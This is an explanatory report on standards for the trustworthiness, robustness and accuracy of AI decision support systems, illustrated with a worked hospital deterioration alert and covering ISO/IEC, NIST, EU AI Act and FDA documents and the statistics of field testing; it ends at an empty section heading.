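# Trustworthiness and robustness standards for AI decision support systems and their field testing

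## What is an AI decision support system, and what is a standard for one?

An AI decision support system is software whose output informs a decision that a person makes and is responsible for. The output may be a score, a warning, a recommendation or a draft judgement. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, banks to judge loan applications, and public employment offices to sort jobseekers. A nurse, a loan officer or a clerk makes the final decision, at least formally.

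A bad score can still do harm, because people tend to follow it. Standards bodies and regulators have therefore written criteria for how accurate, reliable, robust and transparent AI systems should be, and they group most of these under "trustworthiness". Engineers can check some of the criteria in a laboratory. Others depend on what happens when hurried staff use the system on real cases, so checking them requires a field test, in which the intended users (or people like them) use the system in its real setting or a realistic one.

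### Who decides

Decision support differs from full automation in the person's part in producing the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two human roles by asking whether the system could produce a decision without a human contribution. If it couldn't, the person is a "gate", or "in the loop". If the system produces decisions by default and a person can only stop or change them, the person is a "switch", or "on the loop". An older scale of levels of automation places these roles at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale treats the step as one more increment. Decision support needs a gate, so software that rejects loan applications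 overnight unless an officer steps in is supervised automation.

This test is hard to apply when staff almost never override a score. In 2014 Poland's public employment service began to sort unemployed people into three profiles, using a scoring system with 24 data points that included age, disability and time out of work. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Officials had designed the score as advice that a clerk could accept or refuse. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under 1 result in 100. Mostly they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many areas clerks in effect left the decision to the computer, while elsewhere they used the score as one part of a wider assessment. After the Constitutional Court ruled against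 the scheme in 2018, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

The Polish clerks count as deciding under the gate test, because Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". Baum and Laux add that effective oversight requires capacity, information and authority as well as the right causal position.

The European Union's highest court (CJEU, 2023) has judged a credit score by its effect. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sends banks a probability that a given consumer will repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA maintained that its clients made the actual decisions. A German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that where a score plays a determining role in granting credit, producing the score is itself an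 automated decision under EU data protection law. The German court had warned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency, having not made the decision, would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would lack the information to give one.

That ruling interprets one article of data protection law and does not settle what counts as decision support in a technical standard. It does suggest that when staff nearly always accept a system's score, testers would be sensible to assess the system as if it made the decision alone. But a low override rate by itself is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because if 99 in 100 scores are right, careful clerks will also override only about 1 in 100. Testers also need to know how often the score was wrong and whether those were the cases the clerks overrode. In the Polish case, the clerks' lack of time and fear of supervisors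 are better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 1% override rate.

A ranking that hides some options is harder to classify. Suppose software ranks 300 job applicants and shows a recruiter the top 20. The recruiter chooses whom to interview and is a gate for that choice. There is no gate for the other 280, whom the software removes much as a spam filter removes messages from an inbox. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the spam filter as its example of a fully automatic decision. Baum and Laux handle mixed cases by asking which decision process one means. For example, a car can require its driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its route by default. By this approach, the ranking supports the decision about interviews and automates the exclusions. The recruiter is at least a switch for the exclusions if they can open the full list,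 and otherwise has no part in them. Testers have to sample the hidden applicants too, because a test that looks only at how well recruiters choose among the 20 would miss a good applicant ranked 45th.

A system can also hide information to different degrees. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can redistribute attention, confidence and responsibility while a human operator keeps formal responsibility for the decision. A list of all 300 names may have much the same effect as a list of 20 if nobody reads past the first page.

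### A hospital alert in numbers

In this invented example, software on a hospital's general wards uses each patient's vital signs and laboratory results to calculate a score for the risk of deterioration, meaning here an emergency transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. When the score passes a set value, the software alerts the ward nurse, who decides whether to examine the patient and call a doctor. The patient deteriorates in 500 of the hospital's 10,000 admissions.

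| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not deteriorate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alert** | 400 true alerts | 950 false alerts | 1,350 |
| **No alert** | 100 misses | 8,550 correct non-alerts | 8,650 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all admissions in which the event occurs, 500 of 10,000, or 5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert goes off, 400 of 500, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of the other patients for whom it does not go off, 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%.

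The nurse, who does not know in advance which column a patient belongs to, needs a different number. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are right: 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. Its counterpart for silence, the *negative predictive value*, is 8,550 of 8,650, or about 99%. So roughly seven alerts in ten are false, even though the system is correct about 90% of the patients who stay stable. Stable patients outnumber the others by 19 to 1, and a tenth of a large group is more people than four fifths of a small one. In general:

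positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For the hospital this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), the same 30%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure falls to about 7% at a hospital where 1% of patients deteriorate and rises to 47% at one where 10% do. A supplier's predictive value from one hospital is therefore of little use to another hospital until that hospital knows its own prevalence.

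The *alert threshold* is the score at which the alert goes off, and someone has to choose it. If a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 90% and cuts specificity to 80%, the alert now catches 450 of the 500 patients and produces 1,900 false alerts, so about 19% of alerts are right. The hospital finds 50 more patients but gets 950 more false alerts, or 19 for each extra patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an early visit can prevent and what else the nurse would have been doing.

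### Kinds of document

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish most of the relevant international standards. In their joint drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Much of what people call "AI standards" does not meet this definition.

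| Kind of document | Who issues it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical report | ISO or IEC | Survey data, results, accounts of the state of the art |
| Technical specification | ISO or IEC | Provisions, possibly requirements, on a subject still in development or without enough agreement for a standard |
| International standard | ISO or IEC | Rules, guidelines or characteristics that have reached consensus |
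| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Technical specifications that put EU legal requirements into practice |
| Voluntary framework | Often a government agency | Aims and suggested practices |
| Regulator's guidance | A regulator | The regulator's current reading of the law |

ISO and IEC do not allow technical reports to contain requirements, recommendations or even permissions, so a supplier's claim of "conformity" with one is meaningless. ISO publishes technical specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback, and may later turn them into full standards. Competing technical specifications may exist on the same subject, provided that none conflicts with an existing international standard.

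Harmonised standards have a legal effect that other kinds lack. The European Commission explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, products that comply with it have a "presumption of conformity" with the law the standard covers, and the burden of proving otherwise is on the authorities. The Commission's voluntary codes of practice for AI do not provide this presumption.

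The verb in each sentence of a standard shows how binding that sentence is. Under the ISO/IEC rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature. A standard for the hospital alert might read, "The supplier shall state the sensitivity at the chosen threshold. The supplier should state it separately for each type of ward." A supplier could then claim conformity without giving the ward figures, but not without giving the overall figure. The engineers' association IEEE gives "shall" the same meaning in its manual, under *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*.

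Even non-binding recommendations can be risky to ignore. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German occupational safety body KAN, warn that a judge or contractual partner could still conclude that a company knew of the recommendations and had to follow them.

The word "shall" in a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to comply. ISO and IEC state that a document imposes no obligation to follow it until, for example, legislation or a contract refers to it. If the hospital writes a standard into its purchase contract, the supplier has to meet it.

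The ISO and IEC drafting rule that causes the most trouble for AI is that requirements must be objectively verifiable, which excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong". ISO and IEC also tell drafters not to specify a product's reliability if no known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A standard therefore could not require an alert to be "sufficiently sensitive" but could require a sensitivity of at least 80%, though a committee writing for every kind of AI system has no grounds for choosing that number.

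### The bodies, and how general standards reach a particular system

ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the international standards on AI. The European counterpart is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards organisations. European Commission officials attend as observers and do not draft. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) issues its own standards.

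These bodies overlap, and European standards can adopt international ones whole. But the Commission considers that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, and has asked for a new standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, attributes such mismatches to different purposes. International work on AI has tended to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses a system, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a hospital could manage its own legal and financial risks from the alert well and still miss 100 patients.

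Most of these standards cover AI systems in general. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of the ten is decision support, though human oversight is close. SC 42's ISO/IEC TR 24027 of 2021 has "AI aided decision making" in its title, but it deals with bias, and as a technical report it cannot set requirements. The JRC expects the core European standards to apply across sectors, and accepts that they may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system (the AI Act's term for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights). They should set out how the provider should choose a measure and show that the choice is appropriate. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since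 27 July 2026 extended providers' deadlines for high-risk systems.

How a standard applies to a system therefore depends largely on the system's stated use. For the hospital alert, a general clause on accuracy means little until the supplier has specified that the system is for nurses on general wards, which patients it covers and what the nurses should do when it goes off. Without those details, nobody can judge whether 80% sensitivity is enough.

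Sector rules supply the rest, and in American medicine they come from the Food and Drug Administration. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. It has to meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as repeated readings from a monitor.
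- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or recommends, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The hospital alert would not be exempt from FDA regulation, even though a nurse makes the decision. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration and alerts a health professional. Such software analyses a pattern, gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. The agency reasons that urgency worsens automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion) because the user has no time to weigh other information.

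The FDA decides whether a ranked list of treatments is a medical device by what the reader can check. A prioritised list of cancer drugs can stay outside the device rules if it shows the basis of the ranking and the studies that best match the patient. The agency classes a similar list of depression treatments as a device if the list leaves out the matching studies and does not give the user the full study reports.

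The FDA's guidance is free to read, but ISO, IEC and IEEE sell many of their standards. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a new standard on agility in systems engineering, circulates publicly as a "Sample Document" with a pointer to the full text. ISO and IEC keep online databases of their terms, so definitions are easier to find than requirements and test methods. Public accounts of a standard often rest on such samples and on third-party guides. A hospital that wants to check a supplier's claim of conformity clause by clause will usually have to buy the document.

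## What do standards bodies mean by trustworthy, reliable and robust?

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Verifiable" means that someone can measure the property or demonstrate it with objective evidence. A note lists 15 characteristics that can contribute to trustworthiness, from accountability to usability, and states that their relevance depends on the context.

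A hospital cannot test an alert for trustworthiness as a single property, because its stakeholders expect different things. Patients may welcome a lower alert threshold, but the nurses who get the extra false alerts may not, and the definition does not rank these expectations. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), uses the same definition and excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. Neither document therefore gives any basis for calling an alert "80% trustworthy". TR 24028 also separates trustworthiness from *trust*, a user's confidence that the system will behave as intended, so nurses can trust a poor alert or distrust a good one.

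### Where robustness sits

Testers have to work with the individual characteristics, which the documents arrange differently. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), standard 22989, is the general glossary of AI terms. ISO/IEC 25059 is a *quality model*, a tree of properties that engineers use to specify and evaluate a product. CEN adopted the first edition of 25059 unchanged as a European standard, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024). A second edition is in preparation. Voting on the draft, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), closed on 12 March 2026, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software quality site, lists a final draft.

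NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 has seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

| Document | Kind | Where it puts robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Technical report, 2020 | Absent from its 12 example characteristics, but discussed later alongside reliability and resilience |
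| ISO/IEC 22989 | International standard, 2022 | Under trustworthiness, separate from reliability |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Technical specification, 2022 | One of 15 characteristics, separate from reliability |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | International standard, 2023 | A sub-characteristic of reliability |
| NIST framework | Voluntary framework, 2023 | Within "valid and reliable" |

If the hospital's contract requires "reliability" as defined in 25059, that requirement includes robustness, but if the contract refers to TS 5723, the hospital has to ask for robustness separately.

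TS 5723 defines reliability for cybersecurity as "consistent intended behaviour and results", and for systems as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The systems definition is easier to test because a supplier has to state the period and conditions. For example, the alert might have to calculate every due score for 30 days while all the ward's monitors are working. An alert could pass that test and still give useless scores once a monitor fails. That would be a failure of robustness, which concerns how a system performs when conditions change.

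Classifying robustness as part of reliability blurs this difference. A draft of the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2022), lists "harsh environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability" among the circumstances that a robust system must withstand. The draft therefore uses reliability to describe one of reliability's own subcategories.

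### "Any circumstances" or "a variety of circumstances"

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the technical report TR 24029-1 on neural networks, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". TS 5723 takes its definition from the 22989 glossary and, according to a source note, changes only "any" to "a variety of". TS 5723 and the glossary both date from July 2022.

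Nobody can show that a system meets the first wording, because a test covers a finite number of circumstances and even a mathematical proof covers only a stated range of inputs. Showing that a system doesn't meet it is easy, since the hospital alert catches none of the 500 deteriorating patients if the power goes out. Every other alert would fail in the same way, so nobody can use the wording to tell good alerts from bad ones. The ISO/IEC report deals mainly with changes in input data but, according to a note in it, the definition is deliberately broader so as not to exclude hardware failure.

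The draft second edition of 25059 keeps "any circumstances" but defines robustness as the *degree* to which a system maintains its correctness. This allows for partial success, but nobody can calculate a degree over an unlimited set of circumstances without first deciding which ones count and how much. CEN's draft also notes that AI systems, especially those using machine learning, do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. This doesn't quite contradict the definition, since an alert could in principle keep the same 80% sensitivity everywhere.

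By contrast, "a variety of circumstances" is too loose, because almost any system would pass unless someone lists the circumstances. A supplier that had tested the alert on both weekdays and weekends could call it robust.

Both wordings are acceptable as definitions, since a definition does not have to contain a test. But if a drafter turns one into a requirement, such as "The alert shall be robust", it breaks ISO and IEC's own rule that requirements must be objectively verifiable. The workflow in TR 24029-1 is consistent with this rule. Its first step is to state the robustness goals and choose the metrics, and only then do testers plan the tests, run them and decide whether the system has passed.

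### A complete robustness claim

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. The paper starts from the intuition that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output. Which changes and outputs matter, and how small the changes must be, depends on what the system is for. A usable robustness claim therefore has to name what stays stable ("robustness of what"), which changes the system withstands ("robustness to what") and the environment in which it operates.

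The aspect of performance that should stay stable depends on which errors do the most harm. A filter that selects safe videos for children should keep harmful ones out, even if it also rejects many acceptable ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alerts. Tamponi and colleagues also want testers to establish performance under normal conditions first, then set how far it may fall. They expect the permitted drop to be smaller where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions.

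They consider "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague, because a model may cope well with varied inputs from one field and fail entirely on inputs from another. They say that which changes matter depends on the use case, the data and the type of model. Software that reads hospital scans may need to cope with different scanners and radiation doses, while software that reads text has to cope with typing errors. Different types of model can also react differently to the same change.

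For the hospital alert, a complete claim could read:

> Removing each patient's latest laboratory results lowers sensitivity from 80% to no less than 75%, and specificity from 90% to no less than 88%. This holds across last year's 10,000 admissions to this hospital's general wards, with the same software version and alert threshold.

The hospital can test this by deleting those results from its stored records, running the software again and counting the alerts. The claim holds if the alert still goes off for at least 375 of the 500 deteriorating patients and for no more than 1,140 of the 9,500 others. At those limits, the missing results would cause 25 more misses and 190 more false alerts. Whether that is tolerable is a clinical judgement.

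The claim is deliberately narrow. A faulty oxygen sensor, a second missing set of results or another hospital would each need a separate claim. The claim also covers only last year's patients. If the alert caught exactly 375 of 500, its true sensitivity with missing results could plausibly be from about 71% to 79%, so a claim about next year's patients would have to allow for chance.

*Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives a similar text example in which a system detects false reports. Testers select equal numbers of true and false reports and generate variants of each with 5% of the words changed at random, to see how much the system's response varies. The example's risk analysis treats classifying a true report as false as the especially serious error. A complete claim would therefore set a separate,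 stricter limit on how many true reports may change category.

### Three awkward systems

Suppose a programming error reverses the alert's score, so that it goes off for the healthiest patients and not for the sickest. AESIA's guide describes reliability partly in the statistical sense, as consistency between earlier and later values, and the reversed alert meets that description because it makes the same mistake every day. It fails both definitions of reliability in TS 5723, because its behaviour is neither "intended" nor "as required". Yet it could pass as robust under either wording, since a system that performs badly everywhere maintains its level of performance. A robustness claim therefore needs to specify a starting level of performance, such as the 80% above, and how far it may fall.

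An alert can also perform well on average but poorly on one ward. Suppose 50 of the 500 deteriorating patients are on a surgical ward, where the alert catches only 10 of them. If it catches 390 of the 450 elsewhere, it still catches 400 of 500 overall, or 80%. Whether this alert is robust depends on whether a change of ward counts as a change of circumstances, which neither wording specifies. The sample claim above would also hide the problem, because it pools all the general wards. Adding "on each ward" to the claim would fix this, although 50 patients are few for a firm estimate.

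An alert that ignores its inputs is harder to detect. For example, an alert that never goes off gives the same output whatever happens to the sensors, the laboratory or the network. It is also correct for 9,500 of 10,000 admissions (95%), while the working alert is correct for 8,950 (89.5%). By overall accuracy, the useless alert is both better and perfectly stable. Its sensitivity of zero shows that it misses every case, so choosing which performance measure should stay stable matters as much as choosing which changes to test.

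A milder version of the same thing, which is sometimes sensible, is to leave oxygen readings out of the alert. Faulty oxygen sensors then can't affect it, but it can miss patients whose oxygen really does fall. So a tester should also check that the score changes when a patient's condition does.

### Accidents and attacks

A loose sensor and an intruder in the hospital network could each send the alert the same falsely normal oxygen reading. The software would make the same mistake in both cases, but EU law classifies them differently.

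Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that Article 15 of the Act separates robustness from cybersecurity. The robustness requirement covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise unintentionally, while the cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both. Their *non-adversarial* robustness, meaning resistance to noise and shifts in the data, roughly matches the Act's robustness. Their *adversarial* robustness, meaning resistance to inputs altered to mislead the model, fits better under the Act's cybersecurity.

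The EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines included resilience to attack in "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 White Paper listed attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's first draft of the Act moved attacks to cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues think one of the Act's recitals, which still includes resistance to attack under "technical robustness", is a leftover from the earlier scheme.

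Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, which covers both accidental and deliberate threats. Under the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity requirement. This suggests that the requirement also covers both kinds of threat, and they warn of regulatory ambiguity.

The international documents also disagree on whether attacks fall under security or robustness. TS 5723 defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts, which is close to the AI Act's approach. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 puts "adversarial" inputs under robustness. A supplier that uses 25059's vocabulary may therefore file its attack tests under robustness, while an EU authority looks for them under cybersecurity.

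The distinction between accidents and attacks affects how to test. Accidental errors are more or less random, so a tester can sample typical ones. An attacker looks for the error that does the most damage, which a random sample may well miss. For example, an alert that tolerates a thousand random sensor faults may still fail when an attacker supplies one carefully chosen reading.

### The case for general definitions

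General definitions give hospitals, banks and regulators a common vocabulary, so they can understand each other's documents, and suppliers that sell to several sectors don't have to learn new terms for each. ISO/IEC expect shared concepts to help buyers compare products. Broad definitions also last longer. A 2021 definition that listed sensor faults, for example, would not cover a system that uses a language model to read nurses' notes.

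The objection is that broad wording lets each supplier choose its own test. One supplier might test its alerts by deleting laboratory results while a competitor changes heart rates by 1%, and both could call their alerts robust. A buyer would learn almost nothing from comparing the two claims, and the supplier with the easier test would probably appear to do better. Tamponi and colleagues warn of arbitrary implementation and doubt that general standards alone can give providers clear enough requirements. In its request for standards, the Commission recognises that some uses and sectors may need more specific rules.

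They propose keeping general standards for terms and principles, and adding standards for each field that would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A shared repository would hold methods and benchmarks, and providers could propose new ones as technology changed. For ward alerts, a field standard might require every supplier to test how the system performs with missing laboratory results, with failed sensors and in a different hospital, and to report sensitivity and specificity for each test.

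This division of labour seems better, because general definitions cannot replace tests and a list of tests needs common terms. Suppliers would still have some discretion, since no committee can foresee the conditions in every ward, and they could tune their software to the listed tests. Someone would also have to keep the lists up to date. But a hospital could at least compare how two alerts handle the same changes, which it cannot do from the word "robust" alone.

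## How are accuracy and reliability measured?

Any claim about robustness needs a measured starting level of performance, such as the hospital alert's 80% sensitivity. Two ISO/IEC technical specifications cover this measurement. *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), or TS 4213, applies to systems that sort cases into classes, as the alert does. *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2023), the final draft of TS 25058, gives advice on every branch of the ISO/IEC 25059 quality model.

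TS 4213 and TS 25058 specify measures and procedures, but neither sets a pass mark. TS 4213 covers only methods of measurement, and TS 25058 leaves out "exact measurements and thresholds" because they depend on the system. A supplier whose alert catches 30% of deteriorating patients could report that figure and still comply with both documents.

### What the specifications ask for

ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets out five steps: choose the task, choose the measures, prepare the software and data, collect the system's outputs, and calculate the results. The measures include accuracy, sensitivity (called "recall"), specificity and positive predictive value (called "precision"). The standard also covers significance tests and reporting. Its introduction warns that accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. For example, an alert that never goes off is highly accurate if the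 event it should detect is rare.

The strictest rules protect the test data. It must not overlap with the training data, competing models must be tested on the same data, and developers must not use the test data to tune a model's settings. Overlap can be hard to notice, as in TS 4213's example of software that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of one person are in both the training and the test data, the software can recognise the voice and repeat the label it learned, which it couldn't do for a new speaker. The hospital has the same problem if a patient with three admissions last year has records in both the training and the test data, so it should split its records by patient, not by admission.

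Software can also learn patterns that result from how people collected the data. If every cat photograph has a high resolution and every dog photograph a low one, a classifier may sort them by resolution. Similarly, if nurses connect the sickest patients to a newer type of monitor, the alert could learn to recognise the monitor.

TS 25058 mostly makes recommendations. Evaluators should choose measures that suit the problem and the stakeholders' aims, test on several representative datasets, set the alert threshold with the people who will use the system, and keep checking the system's performance on live data. They should also assess how unpredictable the system is, but can choose how to measure this.

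ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* will replace the 2022 edition of TS 4213 and cover more kinds of system. ISO/IEC registered it as a draft international standard on 29 May 2026. A working group has also drafted a second edition of TS 25058, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, which will replace the 2024 edition and add a set of quality measures.

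### Ranking and probability

People use a risk score both to rank patients and as a probability, and a system can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

Testers use the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") to assess *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients by risk. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The hospital's original threshold gives one point on the curve, 80% sensitivity at a 10% false positive rate, and the lower threshold gives another, 90% at 20%. Connecting the bottom-left corner of the graph, these two points and the top-right corner with straight lines gives a curve with an area of 0.885 under it. This area, the *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, counting ties as half. It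 is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ranking.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom the software gives a 20% risk, about 20% should deteriorate. Suppose the hospital uses its two thresholds to divide the 10,000 admissions into three bands, and the software shows these probabilities:

| Risk band | Admissions | Deteriorated | Observed share | Average probability shown |
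| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (alert) | 1,350 | 400 | 30% | 60% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 20% |
| Low | 7,650 | 50 | 0.7% | 2% |

The bands are in the right order, so the ranking is good. But a nurse who reads "60%" will expect most of these patients to deteriorate, and only 30% do. Halving every probability would bring the predictions much closer to the observed rates without changing the AUROC.

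The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gap between the last two columns, weighting each band by its share of all cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |observed share − average probability|

For the alert this gives 0.135 × 0.304 + 0.100 × 0.150 + 0.765 × 0.013, or about 0.066. The average error is only 6.6 percentage points because three quarters of admissions are in the low band, where the gap is 1.3 points. Among the patients the nurse has to visit, the error is 30 points. A supplier should therefore report the error for each band as well as the average.

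Software can also have a good ECE without separating patients who deteriorate from those who don't. Since 5% of patients deteriorate, software that gives everyone a 5% risk has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorates, 0 if not), so lower is better. If every patient in a band gets the band's average probability, the alert scores 0.053, which is worse than the 0.048 of the software that gives everyone 5%. Replacing the displayed probabilities with the share of patients who deteriorated in each band would cut the alert's score to 0.038.

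A wrong probability does no harm if the nurse only hears an alarm and the hospital chose the alarm threshold by counting true and false alerts. It does harm if the screen shows the number, or if hospital policy is to call a doctor whenever the risk passes 50%. TS 4213 has a clause on the ROC curve but none headed "calibration", so a buyer should ask for calibration results separately.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to 15 language models that carried out multi-step tasks and then rated their own confidence. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, here the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, had improved on one set of tasks but not on the other. Someone deciding which answers to check needs discrimination more than calibration, because a model that is 80% confident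 in every answer can be well calibrated without showing which fifth of the answers are wrong.

### How much a test can show

Suppose the hospital's test records include 100 patients who deteriorated, and the alert caught 80 of them. Another 100 patients would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval allows for this: if the hospital repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. A common formula, Wilson's, for a proportion p among n cases is:

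[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 80 of 100 it gives 71% to 87%. The same measured sensitivity means much less in a small test:

| Deteriorating patients in the test | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |

Sensitivity is measured only on patients who deteriorate. To find 100 of them, the hospital needs about 2,000 admissions if 5% of patients deteriorate, and about 10,000 if 1% do. Trials that compare care with and without a system need a separate sample size calculation.

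Small subgroups can reveal large faults but not moderate ones. If the alert catches only 10 of 50 deteriorating patients on a surgical ward, the interval is 11% to 33%, well below 80%. If it catches 35 of 50, the interval is 56% to 81%, and the hospital can't tell whether the ward has a problem. When a hospital checks many wards, some will look bad by chance. TS 4213 lists two standard corrections for such multiple comparisons.

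A test with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". So 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. These calculations don't apply to 300 readings from one patient's monitor on one night, because the readings aren't independent.

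Repeated runs of a language model raise the same problem, because they add no new cases. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 patient descriptions to 22 OpenAI models ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Only two descriptions were emergencies, and most models got both right in all 20 runs. With two cases, the confidence interval is still 16% to 100%. The best model, o1-mini, gave 331 correct answers out of 450, or 74%, with a reported interval of 69% to 78%. That interval treats the 450 answers as independent. If the 45 cases are counted instead, the interval for new patients could be as wide as 59% to 84%.

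*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the larger population of similar questions. More runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as one likes, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain until the test has more questions. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It wants evaluators to define which one they are measuring and to disclose their assumptions. A hospital choosing software for next year's patients nearly always needs to know generalized accuracy.

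The NIST report also demonstrates a statistical technique, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions. It can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging logical arguments, but their results on any one question were more consistent for the table problems.

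NIST's guidance on running such tests is less settled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, which offers voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University object in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a model that always fails on the same cases is easier to manage than one that fails on different cases each time.

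### Running the same case again

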